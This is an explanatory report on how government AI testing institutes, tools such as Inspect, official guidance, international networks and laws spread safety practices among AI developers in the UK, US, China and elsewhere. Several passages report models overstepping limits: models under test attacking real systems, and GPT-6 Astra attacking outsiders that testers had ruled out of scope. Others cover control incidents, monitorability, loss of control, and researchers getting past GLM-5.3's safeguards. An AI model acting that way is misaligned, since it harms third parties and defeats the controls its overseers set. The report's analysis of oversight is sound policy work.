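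Dependence on developers' goodwill is more a political weakness than a scientific one. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a September 2026 *Financial Times* report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. An institute that relies on developers to let it test their models also has a reason to avoid annoying them. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as treading a delicate path as calls for regulation grow louder.

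Cooperation has given the testers useful things that would be difficult to require by law, such as a model without its safeguards and quick conversations with the engineers who can fix it. Testers also don't need permission to test a model whose weights anyone can download. In July 2026, AISI and the American centre published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability. But early access matters most for closed models, and their developers can refuse to provide it.

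Parliament has had trouble getting the institute's attention too. That September, the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained that it had asked for a meeting in July and waited almost two months for confirmation. The delay matters less than access to models, but voluntary testing relies on public trust, and MPs are among the few people who can check how the institute uses its privileged position.

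Finally, a test result does not bind the developer, which can still release a model that failed. The institutes say they supply evidence and leave responsibility for the product with the company that built it. This approach has some merit, because if a government approved a model, it might share the blame when the model went wrong, and the company might do less testing of its own. Published results can also influence people other than the developer. After AISI showed in April 2026 that Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses, Britain's technology secretary said that many other countries wanted to learn from the institute's work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

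### The letter of 29 November 2026

In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell (2026), warned that AI's abilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They said they believed this but remained "highly uncertain". Burnham asked the institute to publish the four-page letter the next day.

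The directors' main worry was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without human involvement. Developers increasingly use AI to make their next models, and the directors thought recursive self-improvement had come "a lot closer in recent months". They also wrote that current safety techniques had significant limitations and that there was "no reliable evidence" these would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). This goes further than AISI's findings about any single model, since it casts doubt on developers' fixes as well as their models.

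The institute's own tests had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months. Woollacott (2026) reports in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that the doubling time had fallen to under five months by February 2026, and that the strongest models since then have improved faster still. Task length would grow almost threefold in a year at the earlier pace and more than fivefold at the later one. These figures come from a narrow set of cyber tasks, so they don't directly measure progress towards self-improvement, but they show how quickly a safeguard designed for last year's model could become inadequate.

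Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, had told The Star in May that what kept her up at night was how fast the technology moves compared with the governments that have to respond (*Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, 2026).

Burnham responded by calling for an international agreement under which people keep control of AI, developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts check their work. He asked AISI to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. He also asked the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with independent evaluation, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). The announcement did not include a power for AISI to test a model if its developer declines.

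## How do government tools and guidance reach other developers?

Testing institutes can directly help only the companies whose models they test. Governments try to influence other developers by giving away testing software, publishing guidance, running joint exercises and working with industry bodies. People who move between government and companies also take methods with them. AISI's software has the clearest record of use, mainly among organisations that specialise in testing models. It is much harder to show that written guidance has changed what a developer does.

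Developers can use government tools and guidance without making a pledge. They face no penalty for ignoring them, so a company can run a test and disregard the result. But the tools and guidance can make a practice cheaper to copy or easier to defend inside a company. For example, a small developer can download a test it could not have afforded to build, and a safety manager who wants money for better monitoring can cite an official document that recommends it.

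### Inspect

In May 2024, AISI released Inspect, the software it uses for many of its own tests. Inspect is free for anyone to use, and its intended users include AI developers, governments, start-ups and academics, according to *Inspect*, an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI tools.

In the software's documentation, AISI calls a test a "task", which has three parts. The dataset is usually a table of questions with the right answers or marking instructions. The solver is the procedure for getting an answer from the model, and may be a single request or an agent that uses tools over many turns. The scorer marks the answer by comparing text, asking a language model to judge it, or following a custom rule.

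One of AISI's worked examples tests whether a model can track what the people in a story know. In the story, Hannah and Noah go onto a patio, where a sweater is in a bucket. Noah leaves, and Hannah moves the sweater to the pantry. The model must then answer where Hannah will look for it. The dataset supplies the correct answer, "pantry", and a language model grades the reply.

A researcher could use Inspect to test for a more dangerous ability, such as hacking, with a dataset of hacking exercises, an agent with a command line as the solver, and a scorer that checks whether the agent found a hidden piece of text. Inspect keeps detailed logs, so a second tester can see what the model did at each step and repeat the run.

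The AI Security Institute also publishes Inspect Evals, partly because evaluators lacked shared standards of measurement. The collection now has more than 200 ready-made tests, including most of the ones developers commonly report results for. Outsiders can therefore check many of a company's published scores without the company's help, as long as the public has access to the model.

Two well-known evaluators rely on Inspect. Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests models for deception, had already run tens of thousands of test samples on its own software, but switched to Inspect after a three-month trial. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, it says it switched partly to avoid duplicating work. METR has built its own testing platform on Inspect and told AISI that the software was "absolutely central" to its evaluations. More than 240 people have contributed code to Inspect. Cavanaugh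 and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, report that several other national institutes also use it.

AISI says that companies use Inspect, a British government tool, but doesn't name a frontier developer among them. The best-documented way Inspect reaches those developers is indirect, through METR, which evaluates OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in partnership with the two companies. Their staff probably read results that METR produced with Inspect. This spreads AISI's way of measuring models, but it doesn't show that either company changed a safeguard as a result.

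By July 2026, AISI had also released its *Engineering Playbook*, a guide to the infrastructure needed for serious testing. It covers isolated machines for running untrusted code, records of every request to a model, and the computing power to host the largest open models. AISI wrote it for individual researchers and for organisations that want to build their own institute.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri want Inspect to become the industry standard, which they think would lower costs for new testing firms. Their other reason is that Inspect stays useful even if politics delays AISI's access to new models. In September 2026, the White House asked developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them, and AISI waited 17 days for access to resume.

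However, a common tool has a drawback. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considers it low-risk for AISI to share Inspect with other institutes, but warns that too much sharing in general could produce a research "monoculture". If every tester uses the same scoring code, a mistake in it can mislead all of them at once, and their agreement will look more reassuring than it should.

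### Written guidance

In mid-2024, the American institute published its first guidance for developers, a draft on managing the risk that people deliberately misuse a model. The 27-page draft sets out seven approaches, with advice on how to carry out each one and be open about it, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. The approaches include anticipating misuse before building a model, protecting the model from theft, testing it, and watching for misuse after release.

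Abbate and Lekas, writing for the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade body, objected that a company that published details of its safeguards could be showing attackers how to get around them. That is a fair point, but a developer could still share the details privately with government testers. They also worried that lawmakers, who often rely on the standards agency's work, would turn the draft's voluntary recommendations into rules without allowing for how hard they were to follow.

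AISI's 2025 paper on emerging practices in safety frameworks covers how to identify risks, reduce them and decide who is responsible. It summarises thinking from companies, governments and researchers, so a developer whose framework matches the paper may have been one of its sources.

The incidents of summer 2026, in which models under test attacked real systems, led to more specific advice. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after its own incident. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes three changes AISI made before resuming them: tighter limits on internet access, monitoring during tests, and a review of how it designs tests and their environments. AISI published these changes partly to help others doing similar work.

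On 12 October, AISI turned to what developers do while building a model. *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argued that rapid progress had outpaced several of the practices companies use to manage risk, and that dangers now arise during development itself. AISI proposed working with developers on the technical controls it considered most urgent. It said it was not seeking to impose requirements, though the results could later inform formal standards.

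Monitoring is one example of why AISI can't give developers a complete set of rules. Its primer *The monitorability of frontier AI systems* (2026), published in December, covers how well people can tell what a system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. Many monitoring techniques are new, and AISI acknowledged that researchers poorly understand how well they work, so a developer could follow the best current advice and still miss a serious problem.

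In October, the American agencies CAISSI, the National Security Agency and the federal cybersecurity agency jointly published more detailed guidance, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026). ("Super intelligence" is the American government's current term for AI.) It contains ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision.

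The agencies advise companies to let an agent reach only approved parts of a network, to run it on single-use infrastructure where possible, and to build a way to stop it quickly. They also advise companies to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in the setup. After an incident, they recommend that companies check and strengthen the containment before restarting, coordinate with anyone affected, notify the government and share information with the public.

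The agencies also defined a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant action that nobody instructed and that breaks limits its operator set. They count an action as instructed if an attacker used hidden instructions to trick the agent into it, so such a trick alone does not create a control incident. Thurnherr had argued that agreed definitions would make an international reporting system easier to build, because without them governments could not compare incidents at different companies.

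In November 2026, Australia published *Securing AI testing environments*, guidance for organisations that test models' cyber abilities, including tests with safeguards switched off. It cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. AISI's tests of GPT-6 Astra support this advice, because the model sometimes attacked outsiders even after the testers ruled them out of scope.

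It is hard to find a developer that credits any of these documents for a change in its practices, and a resemblance between a document and a developer's practices is weak evidence of influence. OpenAI tightened its controls on Astra in August, two months before the American agencies recommended much the same. On 28 September, two weeks before AISI's statement on development, OpenAI argued in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for good results.

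On this subject, a leading developer was ahead of the official guidance, at least on paper. The guidance is more likely to matter to companies that have fewer safety staff or have not yet had an incident of their own. Those companies also publish less, so any effect would be hard to see. The 2026 documents are only weeks old, so it is too soon to judge them.

### The international network

The institutes pass on methods through an international network. Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in 2024. In late 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They met industry leaders and campaigners in Seoul in July 2026, around the time they completed their first guidance on best practice, according to AISI's *International evaluation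 best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Thurnherr points out that developers would benefit if institutes agreed on their methods, because they wouldn't have to satisfy conflicting expectations in each country. But Thurnherr argues against Britain and America sharing unreleased models or pre-release test results with the whole network by default. A leak could help a rival state or company, and developers that lost trust in an institute might stop cooperating with it. Under this arrangement, most members would learn how to test frontier models but would not get access to them before release.

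The network has published three joint exercises: a pilot in November 2024, tests of languages and cybersecurity in February 2025, and tests of AI agents in July 2025. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) uses the published reports to record, for each of ten institutes in each exercise, who designed the tests and whether the institute ran the models itself. This gives 29 records rather than 30 because the United States missed the last exercise.

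The institutes that led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. The other institutes' roles varied a good deal.

| Institute | What it did | Did it run models? |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Led the language tests, wrote the guide for marking answers and built the tool that calculated scores | Yes |
| Australia | Ran independent tests in both 2025 exercises | Yes |
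| EU AI Office | Ran tests of agents that others had designed | Yes |
| Kenya | Marked and analysed answers in Kiswahili, then wrote new agent tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation | No record of it |
| Canada | Translated, marked and analysed answers in Cantonese and Farsi | No record of it |

Kenya's role grew between the two 2025 exercises. Its institute was one of only two outside the leadership to write new tasks for the agent tests, and its staff co-authored the resulting report, but the leaders ran Kenya's tasks and scored them with their own tools. National wealth doesn't fully explain this division of work, since Canada was in much the same position. Adan and colleagues could not tell from the reports whether either country had wanted to run models.

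Their study covers roles and did not measure what anyone learned. But an institute that runs a test finds out how the settings change the result and which failures come from the software, and its staff could repeat the work on the next model. An institute that only writes questions or marks answers gets less of this practice. The institutes that already knew the most therefore probably learned the most from the exercises. Adan and colleagues propose giving every participant direct access to the models and having each one lead at least one part of an exercise.

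The division of labour may also have made the tests worse. In the agent exercise, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. The network has no Indian member, and the Kenyans, who were well placed to spot mistakes in Kiswahili, had no control over the scoring tools. Adan and colleagues do not claim that this caused the errors. Several leading developers promised in New Delhi to evaluate their models in more languages. A developer that borrowed this kind of scoring could wrongly conclude that its model was safe in one of those languages.

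### People who move

People who move between government and AI companies take some knowledge with them. Some of the AI Security Institute's staff came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri think the institute has recruited technical talent effectively despite paying less than private companies. In the other direction, Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic in 2025, and Rishi Sunak became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft later that year.

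An official who joins a developer can explain what government testers look for, and a developer's employee who joins a government institute can explain which internal controls are realistic. Hiring probably spreads this knowledge faster than written guidance does, but it leaves almost no public record that would let outsiders link a particular practice to a particular hire. It also creates a conflict of interest, because a tester who hopes to work for a developer has a reason to be lenient with it.

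Officials and industry representatives also meet on expert committees. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) lists Lee Wan Sie of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum on the same steering committee, alongside academics and campaigners. The members took part as individuals.

### The Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched the Frontier Model Forum on 26 July 2023, five days after promising the White House that they would join a body for shared safety standards. They had presumably been preparing it while they negotiated the promise, since five days is very little time to plan an organisation. Amazon and Meta joined later.

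The developers in the Frontier Model Forum have to answer the same government requests, which are often broad, so they have good reason to work out the details together. The forum's *Early Best Practices for Frontier AI Safety Evaluations* addresses questions the governments left open, such as what to evaluate and how to analyse the results, and notes that the science of measuring AI safety is still immature.

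The Frontier Model Forum's later technical report, *Frontier Capability Assessments*, covers tests for abilities that could increase risks to the public. The areas it covers are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, advanced cyber threats and some kinds of autonomous behaviour, which closely match what governments had asked about. The match is weak evidence of government influence because officials had taken parts of their own lists, such as Britain's in 2023, from the companies.

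The forum presents the report as a view of the whole field and does not describe any single company's methods. This may make it easier for companies to share what they know, and newer developers can learn from the report what leading companies consider normal. But outsiders can't use it to check whether a particular company, such as Meta or Microsoft, follows a given practice unless that company states publicly which parts it has adopted.

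Critics worry that companies will end up writing the standards by which others judge them. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation insists that developers alone should not set safety standards under any federal law, though it accepts that they have much of the technical expertise. Its argument is about legislation in general, but it applies to the forum too, since lawmakers who need technical detail may well start from what the industry has already published.

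Companies' influence is more concerning when they decide how much danger the public should accept than when they decide how to test models. They know more than anyone else about how to get a model to show its full abilities, so an official who ignored them would probably write a worse test. But they have a much weaker claim to set the limit on danger, because a looser limit lets them release more products. Without the common thresholds that governments planned at Seoul, each developer still sets its own.

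## Have the practices spread beyond American companies?

Safety practices have spread beyond American companies, but unevenly and often late. Seventeen Chinese companies signed domestic safety commitments in December 2024, but DeepSeek, one of the best-known signatories, did not publish a policy on severe risks until December 2026. Elsewhere, some developers have published full frameworks and others have published nothing. These differences matter more than they did in 2023 because the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, are now only months behind the leading closed ones.

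### China's domestic commitments

The China AI Industry Alliance, a consortium guided by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, organised the Chinese commitments. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) lists the first signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and ByteDance's cloud business. All three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI) also signed the Chinese ones.

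| Subject | Chinese commitments | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on risk | Define "realistic" risk baselines | Set and explain thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable |
| If safeguards fall short | No promise | Do not develop or deploy the model |
| Testing | Red-team before each release or update, with priority for reasoning and for uses such as healthcare, finance and law | Assess severe risks before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training |
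| Responsibility | Name a leader and form specialist teams | Assign roles and resources |
| Security | Protect training data, users' data and infrastructure | Protect unreleased model weights |
| Open release | Take "appropriate safety measures" | No separate promise |
| Publication | Disclose safety measures and each model's abilities, limits and risks | Report similar information, and publish a framework by February 2025 |

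Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, thinks the Seoul commitments directly inspired the Chinese text, because the wording is similar and in places identical. The organisers had approached Chinese companies before the Seoul summit, and only Zhipu signed there. But China often launches a domestic version of an idea before it joins an international one, as when it announced its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before signing the Bletchley Declaration. If Singer is right, a British and Korean initiative influenced more than a dozen companies that never signed it.

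However, the Chinese version left out the most demanding part. None of its six promises requires a company to say what would make it hold back a model. Singer suggests that such red lines looked too restrictive to a government that wanted AI to boost the economy and was still trying to reassure technology companies after its earlier crackdown.

The ministry's backing may still give the promises more force than a Western pledge. Recommendations and a pledge from the same alliance in 2019 and 2020 later formed the basis of Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes. Chinese companies therefore have some reason to expect that a voluntary promise could become law.

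The alliance's commitments were updated in July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that five more companies signed and that the new text called for stronger assessment of misuse "in frontier fields". DeepSeek was missing from this second round, according to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, although that alone does not show that it had dropped its original commitments.

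### Why three Seoul signatories published nothing

By December 2025 Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had still not published the frameworks they promised at Seoul, most likely because nobody with power over them was asking for one. China had signed neither of the governments' statements at Seoul, and the domestic commitments neither required a framework nor set a deadline.

Chinese regulators had different requirements. Since August 2023, companies offering generative AI that could influence public opinion have had to register their models and pass a security assessment before release. A 2025 national standard covers 31 categories of risk, from discrimination to unreliable service. Zhang and colleagues conclude that these rules mainly address harmful content and ordinary security, and do much less to prevent a catastrophe. A company that had just met these requirements may have seen little benefit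 in writing another document for foreign governments.

This explanation is mostly inference, and it must be incomplete, because Mistral, Inflection and the Technology Innovation Institute, none of which is Chinese, had published no framework by then either. Smaller developers in any country may have had few staff to write one, or may have thought their models too weak to need one.

### What Chinese state bodies do

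The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, helps set standards, announced the 2024 commitments and tests models. In November 2025 it reported on fifteen models that write code, from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family, and rated two high-risk. One of its concerns was how often a person without expertise could get complete attack code from a model. CAICT has since invited companies to register for a new round of assessments, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. There is no public example of a developer fixing a flaw because of these tests, so the evidence that they changed developers' practices is weaker than for the British and American tests.

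China also has a self-described counterpart to the foreign testing institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, which began work in February 2025 (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The most detailed Chinese model for a framework is a scheme that the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published in July 2025. It sets "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" for unacceptable risk. A model that crosses a red line could face limits on further development or release. The laboratory has tested models for such risks and published the results, but other developers don't have to adopt the scheme.

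In 2026 the Chinese government began to demand more of AI companies. On 2 April the industry ministry and nine other bodies issued rules requiring companies to set up AI ethics committees to review projects, according to AI Safety in China's *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats*. By July officials were talking to Chinese companies about export restrictions or licences for advanced models, possibly including open-weight ones, according to a summary of Reuters reporting by RANE (2026), a risk consultancy. New export controls followed, but AI Safety in China concluded in October that they would not end the open release of models.

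### Z.ai holds back a model

In August 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai abroad, said it would keep the weights of its new model GLM-5.3 private for two more weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. During that time it gave selected security partners access and worked on its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Z.ai had deliberately trained the model on cyber tasks. A Concordia AI researcher quoted in *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) believed no Chinese developer had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds before.

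Z.ai had no published framework as of June, so it carried out a practice it had not properly announced. The Future of Life Institute had already judged Z.ai more transparent than its Chinese peers. It is much less clear whether government caused this. Officials in Beijing and Washington were considering limits on open models that summer, which gave Z.ai a reason to look careful. It was also planning a second stock market listing, in Shanghai.

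The delay did not produce strong safeguards. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) got past the model's protections in 64% to 100% of simulated attacks, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's protected models. They work for Anthropic, a competitor that sells closed models, so they are not neutral. But Z.ai itself acknowledged that it could not control how people changed or used the model once the weights were public.

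The American testing centre had published its own assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber abilities twelve days earlier. It had also examined the safeguards of the previous version, GLM-5.2, when it was called CAISI. The company had already released both models when the centre tested them, so the centre could warn users but not affect the decision to release.

### DeepSeek's policy

DeepSeek published a summary of its risk policy on 3 December 2026. It had reportedly tested its models for self-replication and cyberattacks before then, but had not published the results. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The EU's Code of Practice lists nearly the same four risks, and DeepSeek also uses the European term "systemic risk". European rules may therefore have influenced the document more than the Seoul commitments did, which DeepSeek never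 signed.

Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes how the company will sort each unreleased model into one of three levels, separately for each danger.

| Level | How the model compares | Condition for releasing weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest open-weight model | Pass the usual safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as the best open-weight model, but behind the best closed ones | Further analysis against red lines, safeguards and committee approval |
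| L3 | At least as strong as the best closed models | Committee approval, and evidence that the remaining risk is well below the red line |

If DeepSeek intends to release a model openly, it will test the model without the filters used on its own website, because people who download the weights won't get those filters. This is a sensible rule that a policy written for closed models would not need.

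The levels have a serious weakness, though, because they depend on what competitors have already released. The bar for extra scrutiny rises whenever somebody publishes a stronger open model. By releasing GLM-5.3, Z.ai presumably raised the level of cyber ability that DeepSeek can reach without its committee's approval. DeepSeek could reply that withholding a model prevents little harm if people can already download a better one. That is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer reasons this way, the most permissive one sets the standard for all of them.

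The committee has at least seven members from management and teams such as security, law and product, and it can invite outside experts. Its name and its role in approving releases fit the ethics committees that the April rules require, which is fairly good evidence that the state influenced this part of the policy. The three levels go beyond what those rules are known to require. The policy is only days old, so it has not had time to change any decisions about models.

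Other Chinese developers have also taken steps on safety. AI Safety in China reported in October that ByteDance had a new safety department and that Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, was curbing offensive cyber use. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and Tencent have published papers on AI security or ethics, mostly about protecting services and infrastructure. Public risk assessments also seem rare. *Дешевле, злее и без соплей* (Antipov, 2026), an article about Chinese developers, reports that only nine of 857 releases had one before launch. Many of those releases may have been minor, so the figure doesn't show how developers treat their most capable models.

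### Developers in four other countries

METR's list of frameworks, together with the later evidence on Mistral, allows a rough comparison of six Seoul signatories in other countries.

| Developer | What it published | Connection with government |
|---|---|---|
| Naver, South Korea | A framework covering misuse and loss of control, in 2024 | Its government co-hosted the Seoul summit |
| Samsung, South Korea | A framework for AI that runs on devices | Same host government |
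| G42, United Arab Emirates | A full framework, in February 2025 | Its chairman is the country's national security adviser |
| Technology Innovation Institute, United Arab Emirates | No framework by December 2025 | Abu Dhabi's government funds it |
| Mistral, France | No public framework by June 2026 | France hosted the summit that set the deadline |
| Cohere, Canada | A framework that barely covers severe risks | Canada's government has helped pay for its computing power |

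Closeness to a government doesn't explain which developers published safety frameworks. The two developers in the United Arab Emirates both have strong official ties, yet G42's framework contains every element METR looks for, while the Technology Innovation Institute had no framework. G42 had an unusual reason to reassure foreigners, because it relies on American chips and has Microsoft as an investor. The US government may therefore have had the most influence on its framework.

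Mistral is the most awkward case for the summit process. It missed a deadline tied to a summit in its own country, and there is no sign that it lost official favour as a result. Tanner and colleagues report that in June 2026 France invited Mistral to join the G7 leaders' discussions with technology companies at Évian. A host government that wants a national company to compete with American ones has little reason to embarrass it over a missing document.

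South Korea's two signatories, Samsung and Naver, differ mainly in what they make. Samsung's framework is for devices. It may suit the smaller models that run on the company's phones, but outsiders can't tell from it what Samsung would do if it trained a much more capable model. Naver's framework is closer to what the Seoul commitments required.

### The Hiroshima Process

The G7, a group of seven large democracies, launched the Hiroshima Process in 2023 under Japan's presidency. That October, the G7 agreed on a voluntary code of conduct that lists eleven actions for organisations developing advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, opened a reporting framework based on the code.

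Participating companies fill in a long questionnaire about how they identify and manage risks, secure their systems, report publicly, handle incidents and label AI-made content. It also covers their safety research and their work on wider social goals. The OECD publishes the answers, so readers can compare companies' replies to the same question. Safety frameworks are harder to compare because every developer organises them differently.

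About twenty organisations took part in the first round of Hiroshima Process reporting, in April 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, and a large group of Japanese companies such as Fujitsu, NEC, NTT and SoftBank. No Japanese company had signed the Seoul commitments, so the process reached companies that the summits had largely missed.

The reports are better evidence of what companies say about their practices than of the practices themselves. A company can describe its red-teaming without publishing results, and it can complete the form without setting a threshold for stopping a release. The American developers had already published much of this information elsewhere. Reporting may have been more useful for the Japanese companies, many of which mainly adapt or apply models, because a firm has to find out who handles incidents before it can answer a question about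 them.

Political support for the Hiroshima Process looks weak. The G7 countries updated its reporting framework in May 2026, but Tanner and colleagues found no reference to the process in the texts G7 leaders adopted a month later.

### Comparing 24 countries

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, November 2026) compares how well prepared 24 countries are to handle the risks of frontier AI. The World Internet Conference, which is based in China, ran the project. Zeng works at the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the 2023 Leverhulme review of company policies. Employees of Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and MiniMax and researchers from SaferAI contributed.

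The researchers used public evidence up to 31 August 2026 to answer 130 yes-or-no questions about each country. They grouped these into 22 indicators and gave each country a tier from S, the best, down to D on every indicator. They did not add up points. A country must meet particular combinations of conditions to reach a tier, and the top tiers often require proof that officials have used a power as well as written it down. The indicator for control over deployment works like this:

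| Tier | What a country needs |
|---|---|
| S | Approval or registration before deployment, mandatory safeguards, published access controls, a way to suspend systems, and a recent case of doing so |
| A | A way to suspend systems and a recent case, plus either approval rules or mandatory safeguards with published test records |
| B | Approval rules or mandatory safeguards, with some disclosure or official action to support them |
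| C | At least one basic control |
| D | None found |

Qiao and colleagues treat levels S and A as "relatively stable arrangements". About two-thirds of the countries reach these levels for setting standards and for monitoring risks, and more than half for laws and policies. Fewer than 40% reach them for red-teaming and safety audits, about a quarter for incident reporting, and about a fifth for control over deployment. High-income countries are better prepared overall, but the researchers deliberately did not calculate national totals or rankings.

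Governments have therefore made the most progress on the parts of safety policy that constrain developers least. Even the one-fifth figure probably overstates their control over dangerous models, because a data-protection authority's action against an ordinary AI product can count as a recent case.

The comparison also measures countries rather than companies, so a country can reach tier A for red-teaming if its institutions publish tests of foreign models and AI systems, even if its own developers test nothing. A "no" means only that the researchers found no public evidence, which puts secretive governments at a disadvantage.

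### Open models a few months behind

AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the leading closed models by four to seven months in cyber ability. If developers of open models don't adopt similar safeguards, a leading American developer's safeguard against a dangerous cyber skill can protect the public for roughly that long.

The recent history of cyber models fits this estimate. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks by itself, and gave access only to trusted defenders. They used it to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software, according to Fasano and colleagues. About four months later Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which also has strong cyberattack abilities, and anyone could soon download it. Anthropic's limits on access had given defenders a head start, but could not keep attackers from getting these abilities for long.

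Four to seven months can still help defenders who use the time well. A company can fix a flaw in its software within weeks of learning about it, though hospitals and small firms often take much longer to install the fix. The time would help less against a biological threat, where defenders might need to develop a new vaccine. AISI's figure covers only cyber ability, and the gap in other fields could be larger or smaller.

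Open models also help defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, used the open model GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models after safeguards on the American models it tried blocked its requests. A developer that releases weights is therefore not necessarily careless.

But nobody can recall the copies of GLM-5.3 that people have already downloaded, so Z.ai's two-week delay was the last chance for a government, or anyone else, to change the outcome.

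## Which voluntary practices have become law?

California law now requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents, which developers once did by choice. New York will require both from 1 January 2027. The European Union has similar requirements, but companies can send their full frameworks to a regulator and publish only a summary. Outside assessment is still mostly voluntary. The EU encourages it through a Code of Practice that companies can choose to sign, and the American state laws largely leave it to the companies.

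| Practice | What companies had promised | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | South Korea's AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one by February 2025 (Seoul) | Act: assess and reduce severe risks. Code: write a framework and send it to the regulator | Publish one and follow it | Publish one | Assess and reduce risks |
| Incident reports | Share information on risks with governments, with no deadline | Act: report "without undue delay". Code: within 2 to 15 days | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours | Set up a system to monitor and respond to incidents |
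| Outside assessment | Use independent experts for major releases (White House) | Code: use outside evaluators, with two exceptions | Disclose any use of them | No duty to commission one | No duty to commission one |

Lawmakers could copy much of the first practice from the companies' existing frameworks, but they had far less to copy on incident reporting. Neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments set a deadline for reporting accidents.

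### What the EU requires

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test their models, assess and reduce severe risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure, according to a summary by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. These duties have applied to new models since August 2025. Companies generally have until August 2027 to make older models comply, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's blog.

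The safety and security chapter of the Code fills in the details that the Act leaves open. Independent experts drafted it over nine months, taking comments from companies and campaigners. The Act's duties bind developers whether or not they sign the Code. But regulators presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act, while one that doesn't sign has to prove its compliance another way.

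The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out much the same steps as OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. A company first writes a framework that divides each severe risk into measurable tiers, usually based on what a model can do. At least one tier must be higher than any the current model has reached. The company then describes the safeguards each tier would need and estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier reached so far.

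Before release, the company analyses the risks and decides whether they are acceptable. It must leave a safety margin, since its tests may understate what the model can do and attackers may defeat its safeguards. If the risks are unacceptable, the company must hold the model back, restrict it or withdraw it, then add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

By the release date, the company must also give a report on the model to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. The report must justify the company's decision, explain what would make that justification fail, and include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test so that officials can see how the model behaved. If the AI Office thinks the company is acting in good faith, the company can submit the full report up to 15 business days late, with a shorter one in the meantime.

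The tiers closely resemble the capability thresholds in company frameworks, and the rule against proceeding with an unacceptable risk resembles the strongest of the Seoul commitments. Each company still defines its own tiers and must justify them to officials, but it doesn't need approval in advance.

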